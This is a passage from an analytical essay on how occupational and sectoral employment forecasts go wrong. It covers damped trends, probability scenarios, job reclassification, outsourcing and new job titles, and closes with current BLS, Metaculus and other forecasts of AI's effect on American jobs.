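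A parabola fitted to a share whose growth has slowed sharply will predict a fall, so its usefulness depends on how often such slowdowns lead to falls. Hunt and Hunt's census counts for 41 named clerical occupations allow a small test. Of these occupations, 32 gained share in the 1960s, and 14 of the 32 then lost share in the 1970s, including bookkeepers, typists, file clerks and postal clerks. Parabolas fitted to the shares of 1950, 1960 and 1970 would have predicted a fall for four of the 32. Three of those predictions were right, but the parabolas missed the other 11 falls. Most of these occupations had gained share faster in the 1960s than in the 1950s, so their earlier shares gave no sign of a fall.

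### Shares that have to add up

If a forecaster fits a curve to each group separately, the forecast shares may not total 100 percent. Straight lines through the same two years always do, because the changes between those years sum to zero, but they can fall below zero. Exponential curves stay positive but may not total 100 percent. Fitted to Fuchs's American shares for 1870 and 1950, they give 66 percent for services, 55 percent for industry and 5 percent for agriculture in 2000, a total of 126 percent.

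The remedy is to extend ratios instead of shares. The forecaster picks one group as the reference, takes the logarithm of every other group's share divided by the reference share, and extends these log-ratios in straight lines. Converting back gives

share of group i = 100 × exp(aᵢ + bᵢ × t) ÷ the sum of exp(aⱼ + bⱼ × t) over all groups

where a is the starting value of each log-ratio, b is its yearly change, and both are zero for the reference group. The shares are always positive and always sum to 100. If there are only two groups, clerks and everyone else, this is the logistic with a ceiling of 100 from the first table. If the lines run through two points, the result is the same as fitting exponentials and scaling them all down by one factor, which is what Bishop and Carter did. For the three sectors in 2000 it gives 52, 44 and 4 percent.

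With three or more groups, a share can rise and then fall even though every log-ratio follows a straight line. Industry gains on agriculture and loses ground to services. Its gains are larger while there are many farmers, and its losses are larger once few are left. The method can therefore predict a peak, but the predicted date may be far off. Straight lines through the 1870 and 1950 figures put the peak of the industrial share shortly after 2000, at 44 percent. The share had peaked by about 1950 and was 25 percent in 2000.

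The choice of curve made little difference to the average error in the 1980s. Bishop and Carter calculated that extending the shares of 12 occupational groups in straight lines instead of logarithms would have raised the error from 6.5 to 7.15 percent of base-year employment, a much smaller change than the gain from following the trend at all.

### Damped trends and breaks

Damping is a compromise between the two naive benchmarks, since φ = 1 continues the trend in full and φ = 0 keeps the share constant. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran the M3 competition on 3,003 past series and reported the results in 2000. Damped trends were more accurate on average than undamped ones, but the annual forecasts reached only six years ahead.

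The clerical series allows two tests of ten-year forecasts, one from 1960 and one from 1970. Continuing the previous decade's rise in full gives an average error of 1.2 points, continuing half the rise gives 1.0, and assuming no change gives 2.4. Two tests are very weak evidence, and the full rise did better than half the rise in the first.

A wider test uses the growth rates that Bishop and Carter projected for 1980–89 from a regression on the 1970s. For the ten groups other than managers and professionals, the average error is 7.9 percentage points with the full trend, 8.1 with the trend damped by half and 12.3 with constant shares. Damping would have done worse than the full trend for managers and professionals, whose jobs grew faster than the trend. For clerical work, damping would have cut the error from 9.0 points to 8.3, and constant shares would have cut it to 7.5. Damping therefore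 added little error over nine years, and it limits the error when a trend ends. Its benefit should grow with the horizon, because projecting the full trend after it has ended adds to the error every year.

Another approach is to look for structural breaks, the points where a series changes its growth rate, and to extend only the latest segment. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) applies this approach to the kind of data that Price studied, allowing a different growth rate in each period when modelling the number of publications since the seventeenth century. For clerical work, a break in 1970 would leave a rise of 1.5 points a decade and a forecast of 25.5 percent for 2020. That is better than the forecast from the full line, but the method can find a break only after it has happened, and the next break reversed the direction of the trend.

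### Allowing for a turn without dating it

If no curve can be trusted to find the turn, a forecaster can still say how likely one is. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Damp the trend, so that the main forecast does not depend on the old growth rate lasting for decades.
2. Describe three outcomes, continuation, plateau and reversal, precisely enough that anyone can later tell which one happened.
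3. Give each a probability, starting from how often similar trends continued or reversed in the past.
4. Run the same procedure from earlier dates and check that outcomes given a 25 percent chance happened about a quarter of the time.

A forecast of clerical work made in 1980 could define a plateau as a 2020 share within one point of 19.6 percent. The record of single clerical occupations gives a starting probability for a reversal. Of 32 whose share rose in the 1950s, three lost share in the 1960s, and in the next decade it was 14 of 32, for a combined 17 of 64, or 27 percent. (About a quarter of the increases that BLS projected for 1984–95 also turned out to be declines, though nobody could have known that in 1980.) The probability for clerical work as a whole could be lower because a broad group is steadier than its parts, or higher because growth had slowed sharply. A reasonable forecaster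 might have chosen 25 percent for reversal, 30 for a plateau and 45 for continuation.

The size of a reversal is also a guess. Here a reversal means that the share falls by 2.5 points a decade, as fast as it had risen since 1950, and the fall is equally likely to begin at any time between 1980 and 2000. If the share instead keeps rising, each decade's rise is half the previous decade's, starting from the 1.5-point rise of the 1970s.

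| Outcome | Probability (%) | Share in 2000 (%) | Share in 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, damped | 45 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| Plateau | 30 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Reversal, average | 25 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Reversal, range | | 14.5 to 19.6 | 9.5 to 14.5 |
| Weighted average | | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| Straight line from 1950 and 1980 | | 24.7 | 29.7 |
| Actual, on the old definitions | | about 16 | 14 to 15 |

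The weighted average for 2020 is about four points too high, compared with 15 for the straight line. Most of the improvement comes from damping, since the damped trend alone would have been six or seven points too high. The average hardly moves before 2000, so on its own it would have given no warning of a turn. The reversal row was more useful to schools and employers because it showed a one-in-four chance that the clerical share would fall by a quarter or more within forty years.

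A forecast of this kind needs a different score from the dissimilarity index. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, so lower scores are better. These probabilities score 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.75² = 0.86 for the reversal. A forecaster who was certain that the rise would continue scores 2, the worst possible. If the rise had continued, the certain forecaster would have scored 0 and the cautious one 0.46. Only a long list of forecasts can show who is better, because a single case favours whoever was most confident in the outcome that occurred.

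The clearest warning in the census figures was the jump from three reversals to 14. A forecaster who used only the latest decade would have put the chance of a reversal at 44 percent, and the weighted average for 2020 would have dropped to about 17 percent. But the 1980 census results took time to appear in comparable categories. Hunt and Hunt were still using preliminary conversion figures in 1986, when the share had probably already turned.

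## How much of the error comes from changing job categories and new kinds of work?

The 1980 census was hard to compare with earlier ones because the Census Bureau had revised its list of occupations. A revision like that can make a sound forecast look wrong or impossible to check. Employers also shift work to other industries without changing the work itself, and people take jobs that had no name when the forecast was made. Correcting for these changes greatly reduces some well-known errors, but it barely reduces the two most important ones, which were failing to predict the growth of managers in the 1980s and the collapse of American factory employment after 2000.

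### What happened to the cashiers

In 1970 the Census Bureau sorted workers into 417 occupations in 12 major groups. In 1980 it used 503 occupations in 13 groups, and some occupations crossed from one group to another. Cashiers had always counted as clerical workers, and the Bureau now made them sales workers. Hunt and Hunt put their number in 1980 at 1.65 million, out of 19.12 million clerical workers and 97.64 million workers of all kinds. Without them, the clerical share of employment in 1980 is

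(19.12 − 1.65) ÷ 97.64 = 17.9 percent

instead of 19.6 percent. Sales gained the 1.7 points that clerical work lost, though nobody had changed jobs. The same subtraction for earlier censuses gives:

| Census | Clerical share, 1970 definitions (%) | Cashiers (%) | Clerical share without cashiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 12.0 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| 1960 | 14.8 | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| 1970 | 18.1 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
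| 1980 | 19.6 | 1.7 | 17.9 |

The clerical share of employment rose in the 1970s, by 1.5 points if cashiers are counted and 0.9 if they are not. But comparing the 1970 share under the old definition, which included cashiers, with the 1980 share under the new one, which did not, shows a fall from 18.1 to 17.9 percent that looks like a turning point. The same revision also removed counter clerks from the clerical group, which lowers the 1980 figure to 17.5 percent. Cashiers supplied more than a third of the decade's gain, so a forecaster studying how computers affected offices had good reason to leave them out, provided he left them out of every year.

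The Census Bureau bridges a break of this kind by taking a sample of households, coding each person's job under both lists, and estimating what proportion of each old category belongs in each new one. The Bureau never did this directly for the 1950 and 1970 lists, so Hunt and Hunt converted the 1950 counts to the 1960 list and then to the 1970 list. Each step added sampling error. The yearly household survey also has a break. Its clerical share drops in 1971, but Hunt and Hunt tell readers to ignore this because the survey had just switched to new codes.

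### People and jobs

Before 1980, BLS projected how many people would work in each occupation. The projections for 1978–90 were the first to use the survey of employers, which counts jobs instead. Rosenthal reports that there were roughly 10 percent more jobs than employed people in 1978. Total employment grew by 20 percent over the 1980s, so anyone who joined the old series to the new one would have mistaken the change in counting method for about five years of growth.

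Counting jobs instead of people changes employment shares because the ratio of jobs to people varied from one occupation to another. Suppose 100 people work and 10 of them have a second job. Five of the 100 are cashiers in their main job, and two others are cashiers in their second job. Cashiers are 5 percent of people counted by main job, but they hold 7 of the 110 jobs, or 6.4 percent.

The two sources also sort people by different rules. Employers list a worker who does two kinds of work under the one that needs more skill, while people answering the census report the one they spend more hours on. Someone who sells for 25 hours a week and manages the shop for 15 is a manager in the employer count and a sales worker in the census.

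### The projections nobody could score

Only 19 percent of the occupations in the BLS projections for 1980–90 were still defined similarly enough to compare at the end of the decade. The proportion had been 47 percent for 1960–75 and 40 percent for 1970–80. It rose to 70 percent for 1984–95, after the employer survey adopted a more stable list of occupations. BLS never evaluated its projections for 1985 because even the broad occupational groups had changed too much to match.

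These gaps leave the record of the 1980s very uncertain. BLS got the direction right for 81 percent of the 132 occupations that Rosenthal could check. Its score for the whole list would be 16 percent if it was wrong about all of the other 555, and 96 percent if it was right about all of them. Neither extreme is likely. But the 132 are not a random sample, since statisticians have most reason to redefine the occupations that are changing fastest, and those are probably the hardest to forecast. The score fell to 72 percent in the next round, when BLS could check most of its list, although other things also differed between the rounds.

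Revisions to job categories also damage the forecasts themselves. In its 1982 handbook of methods, which Bishop and Carter quote, BLS told analysts not to extend a trend for any occupation that the survey had added, dropped or redefined, but to hold its current staffing ratio constant. This rule sensibly guards against false trends, but it also discards real ones in the occupations that are changing. The new classification of 1983 made the problem worse, because analysts could not extend the changes between the 1970 and 1980 censuses, and much of the employer data from later survey rounds did not match the data from before 1983. The early employer data were also limited, since only 13 states had taken part in the survey's first round.

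### Managers, sales workers and machine operators after correction

Before comparing the 1981 projections with the outcome, Bishop and Carter moved the reclassified occupations to their new groups in both the base year and the projection. For example, they moved accountants, personnel specialists and inspectors into the managerial group, and ships' officers and railway conductors out of it. They left some small occupations where they were because there were no separate figures for them. The table shows percentage growth for some of the groups, as BLS projected it for 1978–90 and as the household survey recorded it for 1978–89.

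| Group | Projected | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and administrators | 20.3 | 56.7 | +36.4 |
| Sales workers | 26.3 | 36.7 | +10.4 |
| Clerical and administrative support | 23.6 | 18.4 | −5.2 |
| Machine operators | 14.1 | −10.0 | −24.1 |
| Labourers | 16.9 | −3.9 | −20.8 |

The errors for managers and machine operators remain after the correction. The employer survey shows them too, with growth of 54 percent for managers and an even steeper fall for machine operators.

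BLS projected that the number of sales workers would grow by 22 percent from 1980 to 1990. It grew by 56 percent, which in Rosenthal's comparison is the largest error for any broad group in the five rounds of projections. Rosenthal traces much of the error to self-employed sales workers, cashiers and stock clerks, whose definitions had all changed between the base year and the target year. In Bishop and Carter's corrected figures, the gap is 10 points instead of 34. The two comparisons start from different years and use different surveys, so the difference between them is only a rough measure, but it suggests that perhaps two-thirds of the error came from changes in the job categories.

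### Factory workers on another firm's payroll

Industry shares have a different problem, because a job can change industry while the worker stays at the same bench. Dey, Houseman and Polivka explain in *Manufacturers’ Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services* that temporary workers in a factory usually work alongside the factory's own staff. Because the agency is their legal employer, official statistics count them in the temporary help industry, which is part of services. When a manufacturer replaces ten employees with ten agency workers, manufacturing loses ten jobs in the statistics.

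Dey and Houseman (2025), in *The Rise of the Contract Workforce in U.S. Manufacturing*, estimated how many such workers there were. They looked at production workers and people who move materials, who make up about 60 percent of the staff that manufacturers hire directly. Agencies report how many machine operators they employ in each area but not where they send them. Dey and Houseman therefore divided them among industries in proportion to direct hiring:

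agency workers in an industry = agency workers in the area × (the industry's direct hires ÷ all direct hires in the area)

with a separate calculation for each occupation. If a city has 200 agency machine operators, and its factories directly employ 900 of the other 1,000 operators, the method assigns 180 of the 200 to factories. The result is too low if factories rely on agencies more than other employers do. A second method, which allows for this, gave nearly identical results from 2006 onwards.

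Agency workers made up 1.7 percent of these core factory workers in 1990, about 5.5 percent in 1997 and 10 percent at the peak in 2015. For every 100 core workers on factory payrolls in 1997, agencies supplied about 6 more, for a total of 106. By 2018 there were 69 on payrolls and about 7 from agencies, for a total of 76. Payroll employment therefore fell by 31 percent and the total by 28 percent, so the switch to agencies explains about a tenth of the fall in payroll employment. It explains 22 percent of the fall measured from 1990, because agency work spread fastest in the early 1990s, when factories were still adding staff of their own.

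Counting agency workers reverses the direction of change in some industries. Between 1990 and 2018, the number of core workers on the payroll fell in chemicals, plastics and rubber, fabricated metals, and transport equipment. With agency workers included, the number rose in all four. A forecast of growth in these industries would have looked wrong in the official figures, even though more people were working in the factories.

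The correction explains much less of the error in BLS's projection of 19.0 million manufacturing jobs in 2010, when there were 12.0 million. If 60 percent of those 12.0 million were core workers, and agencies supplied another tenth of the core workforce, about 0.8 million factory workers were missing from the count. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2012), in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services*, estimate that staffing agencies added 9.2 percent to manufacturing employment in 2006, up from 2.3 percent in 1989, which would raise the number to 1.1 million. Most of these workers were already there when BLS made its projection, since Dey and Houseman find that the number of agency workers in factories held steady for some years after 1997. Only an increase after 2000 could have contributed to the error, and that increase was small compared with the total of 7 million.

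Agency work may have misled forecasters less directly. They derive factory jobs from expected output and expected output per worker, and leaving agency workers out of the count inflates output per worker. In 1990–97, output per core worker grew more than half a percentage point a year more slowly than the payroll figures implied. That bias is modest compared with measured manufacturing productivity growth of more than 4 percent a year.

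Reclassification has also returned some factory jobs to the manufacturing statistics. Professional employer organisations take over their clients' payroll and personnel work and become the legal employer of the clients' staff. Over the period that Dey and Houseman studied, BLS and the states were gradually moving these workers into the clients' industries. By 2018 they made up about 9 percent of all agency workers in core factory jobs, and each one moved added a manufacturing job to the statistics without anyone being hired.

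### Manufacturers without factories

*A Portrait of US Factoryless Goods Producers* explains that American statistics place companies outside manufacturing if they design a product, own the brand and direct production but pay other firms to make everything. Many count as wholesalers. Bernard and Fort, in *Factoryless Goods Producers in the US*, calculated that counting these establishments as manufacturers would have moved between 595,000 and 1,311,000 workers into manufacturing in 2002, and between 431,000 and 1,934,000 in 2007.

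The range is wide because it depends on how much control over production a wholesaler must have to be counted. The group shrank by 164,000 workers in those five years on the narrow definition and grew by 623,000 on the broad one. The upper figure for 2007 is about one-seventh of the roughly 14 million jobs then in manufacturing, enough to change the sector's share noticeably. Statisticians planned to count these firms as manufacturers in the 2012 Economic Census, but they dropped the plan after the manufacturing lobby objected.

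An economist studying who creates and sells goods has a case for counting workers at factoryless goods producers as manufacturing workers. But few of them operate machines, so reclassifying them would not help someone who trained as a machinist because of a BLS projection. A 2018 study by Fort, Pierce and Schott, cited in *A Portrait of US Factoryless Goods Producers*, found that three-quarters of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1977 and 2012 came from plants that closed while the company that owned them carried on. Some of those companies may have kept their designers and become factoryless, but the production jobs at the closed plants were gone.

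### Services that firms once performed for themselves

The most familiar claim about relabelling is that jobs such as bookkeeping moved from manufacturing to services in the statistics when manufacturers began buying the work from specialist firms instead of doing it themselves. The economist Giuseppe Berlingieri measured this effect with American input-output tables for 1947 to 2002. Holding consumers' final demand constant, he found that changes in what firms bought from one another accounted for 36 percent of the rise in services' share of employment and 25 percent of the fall in manufacturing's share.

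Those percentages overstate relabelling, because firms also began to use services that nobody had performed in-house. Berlingieri's narrower calculation holds firms' purchases of professional and business services, such as accounting, law, cleaning and security, at their 1947 level. In that case the service share would have been 3 points lower, which is 14 percent of its rise, and the manufacturing share 2.9 points higher, which is 16 percent of its fall. For the most recent years the figure is 21 percent for both. Outsourcing of other services, such as transport, would add to these figures.

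Data on occupations support this reading. The occupations typical of business services held an almost constant share of all employment from 1970 onwards, but fewer people in them worked for manufacturers and more worked for specialist firms.

Most of the growth of services was a change in the work people did. Duernecker and Herrendorf (2022), in *Structural Transformation of Occupation Employment*, sorted workers in 182 censuses from 67 countries by occupation, which stays the same when a job is outsourced from one sector to another. The share in service occupations rose from 23 percent at an income of $1,000 per person, in 1990 dollars, to 84 percent at $30,000, while the service sector's share rose from 26 to 80 percent. If outsourcing had only reclassified existing jobs, the share in service occupations would have hardly changed. Duernecker and Herrendorf add that they cannot tell from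 their evidence how much outsourcing took place.

The equation that Fuchs fitted in 1980 explained 13 of the 21 percentage points that services gained between 1978 and 2010. If relabelling made up 21 percent of the gain, it contributed more than 4 points, about half of what the equation missed. Relabelling's contribution to the error is smaller than that, because firms were already outsourcing in the decades that Fuchs used to fit the curve, and the equation's projection included some of that trend.

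Outsourcing shouldn't affect forecasts of occupations, but with the usual method it does, through the staffing ratios. Suppose factories employ 500 people, including 20 cleaners, and cleaning contractors employ another 20 cleaners. Over ten years the factories hand all their cleaning to contractors, leaving 480 factory workers and 40 contract cleaners. The total is still 40 cleaners. A forecaster who predicts the size of both industries exactly, but assumes cleaners are still 4 percent of factory workers, forecasts 0.04 × 480 + 40, or about 59 cleaners. The forecast is too high because it counts the same cleaners in both the industry they left and the one they joined.

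### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The remaining difficulty is work that was not on any list when forecasters made their predictions. The best measure of it comes from an index that Census Bureau coders use to classify people's descriptions of their own jobs. The index groups about 35,000 occupation titles into several hundred broader census occupations. When coders repeatedly find a title they cannot place, they refer it to managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 to find the additions. They used software to match similar titles, then discarded mere rewordings by hand. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already in the index.

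The additions to the index include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and sommelier in 2010. People had done most of these jobs for years before the jobs were common enough to be listed. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the 1910 census that they were aeroplane inventors, four decades before the index included airplane designers.

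The Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the number of workers in new titles has to come from an assumption:

workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

If an occupation has a million workers and 200 titles, 50 of them new, Autor and colleagues count a quarter of the workers, or 250,000 people, as doing new work. Using this method, they estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

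The estimate is rough, partly because it treats every title within an occupation as equally common. In the full records of the 1940 census, which show the titles people actually gave, the number of workers in new titles rose with the proportion of new titles, but by less than the formula implies. This suggests that the estimate exaggerates new work in the occupations with the most additions. On the other hand, the Bureau rarely deletes titles that have died out. Keeping them lowers the estimate, because the formula divides by the total number of titles. It also makes the index useless for measuring how much old work has disappeared.

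New work causes errors in a forecast of employment shares only if it appears in different parts of the economy from the old work. "Fingernail technician", for example, entered the index in 2000, but it belongs to a census occupation for miscellaneous personal appearance workers, and a forecast of that occupation could be right even if nobody had foreseen the title. The 60 percent is therefore not the share of the labour market that forecasters could not have foreseen.

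Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles were spread across broad occupations in much the same way as existing jobs. After 1980, far fewer appeared in production, clerical, construction and transport work. New work for college graduates became concentrated in the professions, while new work for people without a college education shifted towards low-paid personal and health services. After forty years of the old pattern, a forecaster in 1981 had little reason to expect this change. In the 1980s the BLS projected too many machine operators and labourers, which fits this account but does not prove that new work caused the errors.

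Autor and colleagues also used the text of American patents since 1920 to study where new titles come from. They separated inventions that resemble what an occupation produces (for nail technicians, a way to strengthen fingernails) from inventions that resemble the tasks its workers perform (for mail handlers, an automatic mail-sorting machine). New titles appeared in occupations with many patents resembling their output. Patents resembling workers' tasks reduced employment and did not bring new titles. Demand also mattered, since occupations exposed to Chinese imports gained new titles more slowly.

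Breakthrough patents predicted the inventions that followed over the next two decades, so forecasters might get some warning from them of where new work will appear. But they would not learn how much new work to expect, which they need to forecast employment shares. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too coarse for firm conclusions about size.

### Computer operators and data scientists

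The number of computer operators, the people who loaded and ran the machines, rose from 868 in 1950 to about 392,000 in 1980. Extrapolating growth from either the 1950s or the 1960s would not have predicted this. The number more than doubled in the 1950s, and two more decades at that rate would have given about 11,000 operators in 1980. It grew 62-fold in the 1960s, and another decade at that rate would have given 7.7 million.

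Even the count is uncertain. Hunt and Hunt's series from the household survey gives 535,000 for 1980, so a forecast could have matched one of the two counts and still missed the other by a third.

The occupation next to it in the tables had already risen and fallen. Tabulating machines sorted and counted punched cards, and computers replaced them.

| Census | Tabulating machine operators | Computer operators | Together |
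|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 9,725 | 868 | 10,593 |
| 1960 | 26,937 | 2,023 | 28,960 |
| 1970 | 8,685 | 124,684 | 133,369 |
| 1980 | 3,345 | 391,909 | 395,254 |

The number of tabulating machine operators peaked around 1960 and fell almost 90 percent in twenty years. But the combined number of tabulating machine and computer operators, who all run data-processing machines, grew without interruption. Some turning points in narrow occupations exist only because the occupational list names workers after their equipment. Hunt and Hunt suspected the same of bookkeeping machine operators, whose number fell from 69,000 in 1972 to 42,000 in 1982. Many of them may have kept doing the books on a general-purpose computer under another title.

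Hunt and Hunt expected computer-related jobs to keep growing rapidly. Computing jobs as a whole did, but computer operators dwindled once computers could run without someone to mount the tapes and start each job. At their peak in the census series, operators were 0.4 percent of all employment. A forecaster in 1950 who missed them entirely would have added less than half a percentage point to the error for the whole economy, much less than the errors for managers or factory workers.

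Data scientists are the recent counterpart. BLS projected that their number would grow by 23 percent, but it grew by 553 percent. Both figures come from the abstract of Heppner's article, which also mentions early signs of demand. If the period was ten years, as in most BLS projections, the number grew by about 21 percent a year, compared with the projected 2 percent.

The abstract doesn't give the years covered or the number of people at the start. The official list of occupations had no separate line for data scientists until its 2018 revision, so a growth rate that starts earlier must use an older or mixed category as its base. Part of the 553 percent increase may therefore be statisticians and analysts whose job titles changed. Relabelling can hardly account for most of a sixfold rise, so the direction and rough scale of the forecast error are credible, but the exact percentage is not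 very reliable.

If there were 30,000 data scientists at the start, BLS missed about 159,000 jobs, or a tenth of one percent of American employment. That was still a serious error for a student choosing a degree, because the projection did not show one of the fastest-growing careers of the period. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that data scientist employment will grow 33.5 percent in ten years, or about 3 percent a year. This projection should be easier to check because data scientists are now listed as a separate occupation.

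## Which of these errors could forecasts of AI and jobs repeat?

Forecasters disagree about whether the United States will have more jobs in 2035 than it has today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3.5 percent more than in 2025. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, where members of the public and a few professional forecasters predict employment, was 2.2 percent fewer. Some heads of AI companies expect far larger losses among office workers. Earlier forecasters used versions of all these methods, and their record suggests how each is likely to go wrong.

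### The BLS projections

BLS expects employment to grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Office and administrative support would lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, partly because of AI tools. Sales would shrink by 1.4 percent, while computer and mathematical occupations would grow by 7.3 percent and healthcare support by 13.3 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) derives total employment from the projected labour force and assumes full employment, so in its method faster productivity growth from AI would raise output but not the number of jobs. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, it would not change industry shares either. It could move jobs between industries by raising productivity more in some than in others, but BLS has no data on which to base such differences and keeps to historical patterns. Because the method assumes full employment,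 the projected growth in total employment is not evidence against mass unemployment.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, AI can affect the forecast for a single occupation when analysts think the evidence is clear enough to change a staffing ratio. Most of these changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain the reasoning for some occupations in the 2023–33 projections in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*.

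| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 (%) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 17.9 | Cheaper software raises demand, and AI systems need developers |
| Personal financial advisers | 17.1 | Older clients prefer human advice |
| Lawyers | 5.2 | Someone must check what AI drafts |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1.2 | AI speeds up document review |
| Credit analysts | −3.9 | AI combines financial data faster |
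| Claims adjusters | −4.4 | AI estimates damage from photographs |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0 | AI can easily do the core tasks |
| Car damage appraisers | −9.2 | AI estimates damage from photographs |
| All occupations | 4.0 | |

The steepest fall in the table is 9.2 percent, in an occupation of 10,500 people. Machovec and colleagues cite photographic process workers as a case where the same approach succeeded. In 2004 digital cameras were replacing film, and BLS projected that the occupation would shrink by 23.6 percent in ten years, although past data showed no decline. It shrank by 67 percent, from 86,300 workers to 28,800. BLS foresaw the turning point, which is rare, but it projected only about a third of the fall even though the evidence was unusually clear.

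The new projection for office work seems to understate the decline in the same way. It implies a fall in the group's share of employment from about 11.0 percent to 10.2 percent by 2035, or 0.8 points. The share fell by 2.1 points between 2014 and 2024, when BLS had projected a fall of 0.6. If it fell by 2.1 points again, or by the same proportion, office work would lose between 2.4 and 3.1 million jobs, three or four times as many as BLS projects. Some of the past fall may come from revisions to the surveys. Even so, BLS projects that the decline will slow sharply as employers acquire a technology suited to office work.

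Caution has also served BLS well. In the 2010s it chose not to lower its projection for truck drivers in anticipation of self-driving vehicles, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

### The Metaculus forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus and submit a probability distribution for a question such as how many software developers the country will have in 2035. The site takes the median of these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Five professional forecasters with strong records also take part and must explain their reasoning. The table shows forecasts of the change in employment between 2025 and 2035.

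| Group | 25th percentile (%) | Median (%) | 75th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −11.3 | −2.2 | 4.5 |
| Registered nurses | 1.4 | 11.8 | 28.7 |
| Engineers | −8.0 | 4.9 | 22.8 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −19.0 | −5.2 | 7.8 |
| Labourers and movers | −22.6 | −6.5 | 6.5 |
| Financial specialists | −26.8 | −9.7 | 3.6 |
| Software developers | −31.8 | −10.4 | 4.9 |

Expected further progress in AI accounts for only about half of the 5.7-point difference between the BLS and Metaculus forecasts of total employment, although Metaculus treats BLS as a baseline with little or no AI. When Metaculus forecasters were asked about employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks, their median was growth of 0.7 percent, 2.9 points above their main forecast. The other half of the difference could come from the AI that already exists, the possibility of a recession or a lower estimate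 of the labour force. If the forecasters assume that the economy grows, their median loss is 1.2 percent instead of 2.2, so the possibility of a recession accounts for about one point. People mistook recessions for effects of technology after earlier automation scares, and this forecast may contain a little of the same error.

BLS expected the number of labourers and movers to shrink slightly between 2008 and 2018, but it grew by more than a quarter. The Metaculus forecasters now expect robots to start displacing warehouse workers by 2035. They may be right this time, but forecasters have predicted this kind of turn before and it did not happen.

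Metaculus has a good record on closed questions, but it acknowledges that most of them covered shorter periods. Nobody can score its forecasts for 2035 for another nine years, and they have already changed. In the first round, forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2 percent by 2035, according to Metaculus's launch announcement. In December, the three occupations with the largest median forecast losses, which include services sales representatives, averaged a loss of 9.6 percent. The two groups may not match exactly, but if they do, forecasters almost halved the expected loss in a year when AI improved quickly.

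### Exposure scores, old and new

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* alongside its 2025–35 projections. The categories combine five sets of scores. Three estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. The other two are based on what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do, matched to the tasks in each occupation. BLS converts every score to a percentile rank, takes the median of the first three and the median of the other two, and uses an algorithm to sort occupations into four categories based on those medians. TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the top category, about a quarter of the 831 on the list. They include web developers and customer service representatives.

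BLS warns that a category is not a forecast of job growth or decline, a warning Frey and Osborne's readers mostly ignored. The ranking also compares occupations only with one another, so it cannot show whether exposure is rising. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, no rank would change. This limit may matter more with time. The theoretical scores assume AI as it was in mid-2023 at the latest, before the systems that now complete long software tasks on their own. They resemble the 2013 workshop's judgements about accountants and paralegals, which aged quickly.

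Other forecasters turn exposure into numbers of jobs by adding assumptions about adoption. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations, though they expect the economy to create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces. Their estimates range from 6 to 16 million, or 3.5 to 9.4 percent of all jobs, depending on how fast employers automate and what happens to demand for labour. They use Leontief and Duchin's approach with better data, and it has the same weakness, because the width of the range comes mainly from two quantities that nobody can yet measure. The range is therefore more informative than the 11 million figure alone.

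### Researchers and executives

The dates AI researchers give in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers two similar questions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that they could fully automate every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is a set of tasks. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060. Both questions, like Simon's 1960 forecast, are about what machines will be able to do, so neither date is a forecast of when employers will need fewer people.

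Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. His forecast has numbers and a deadline of 2030, so people can check it. Such predictions have often lost their dates by the time they reach general advice for job seekers. For example, the recruitment consultancy Korn Ferry mentions technology leaders who think that up to half of entry-level office jobs could disappear "soon".

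Heads of AI companies know more about the technology than outside forecasters do, including what their unreleased models can do. But Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows how little such knowledge may reveal about employment. Company heads also have a reason to describe their products as powerful, because they sell them. The dates they predict are therefore likely to be too early.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

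Some analysts now look for AI's effect in employment figures rather than in forecasts. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the best-known attempt, by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. The researchers write that the workers who would have filled those jobs are "not being hired in the first place". They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the shortfall.

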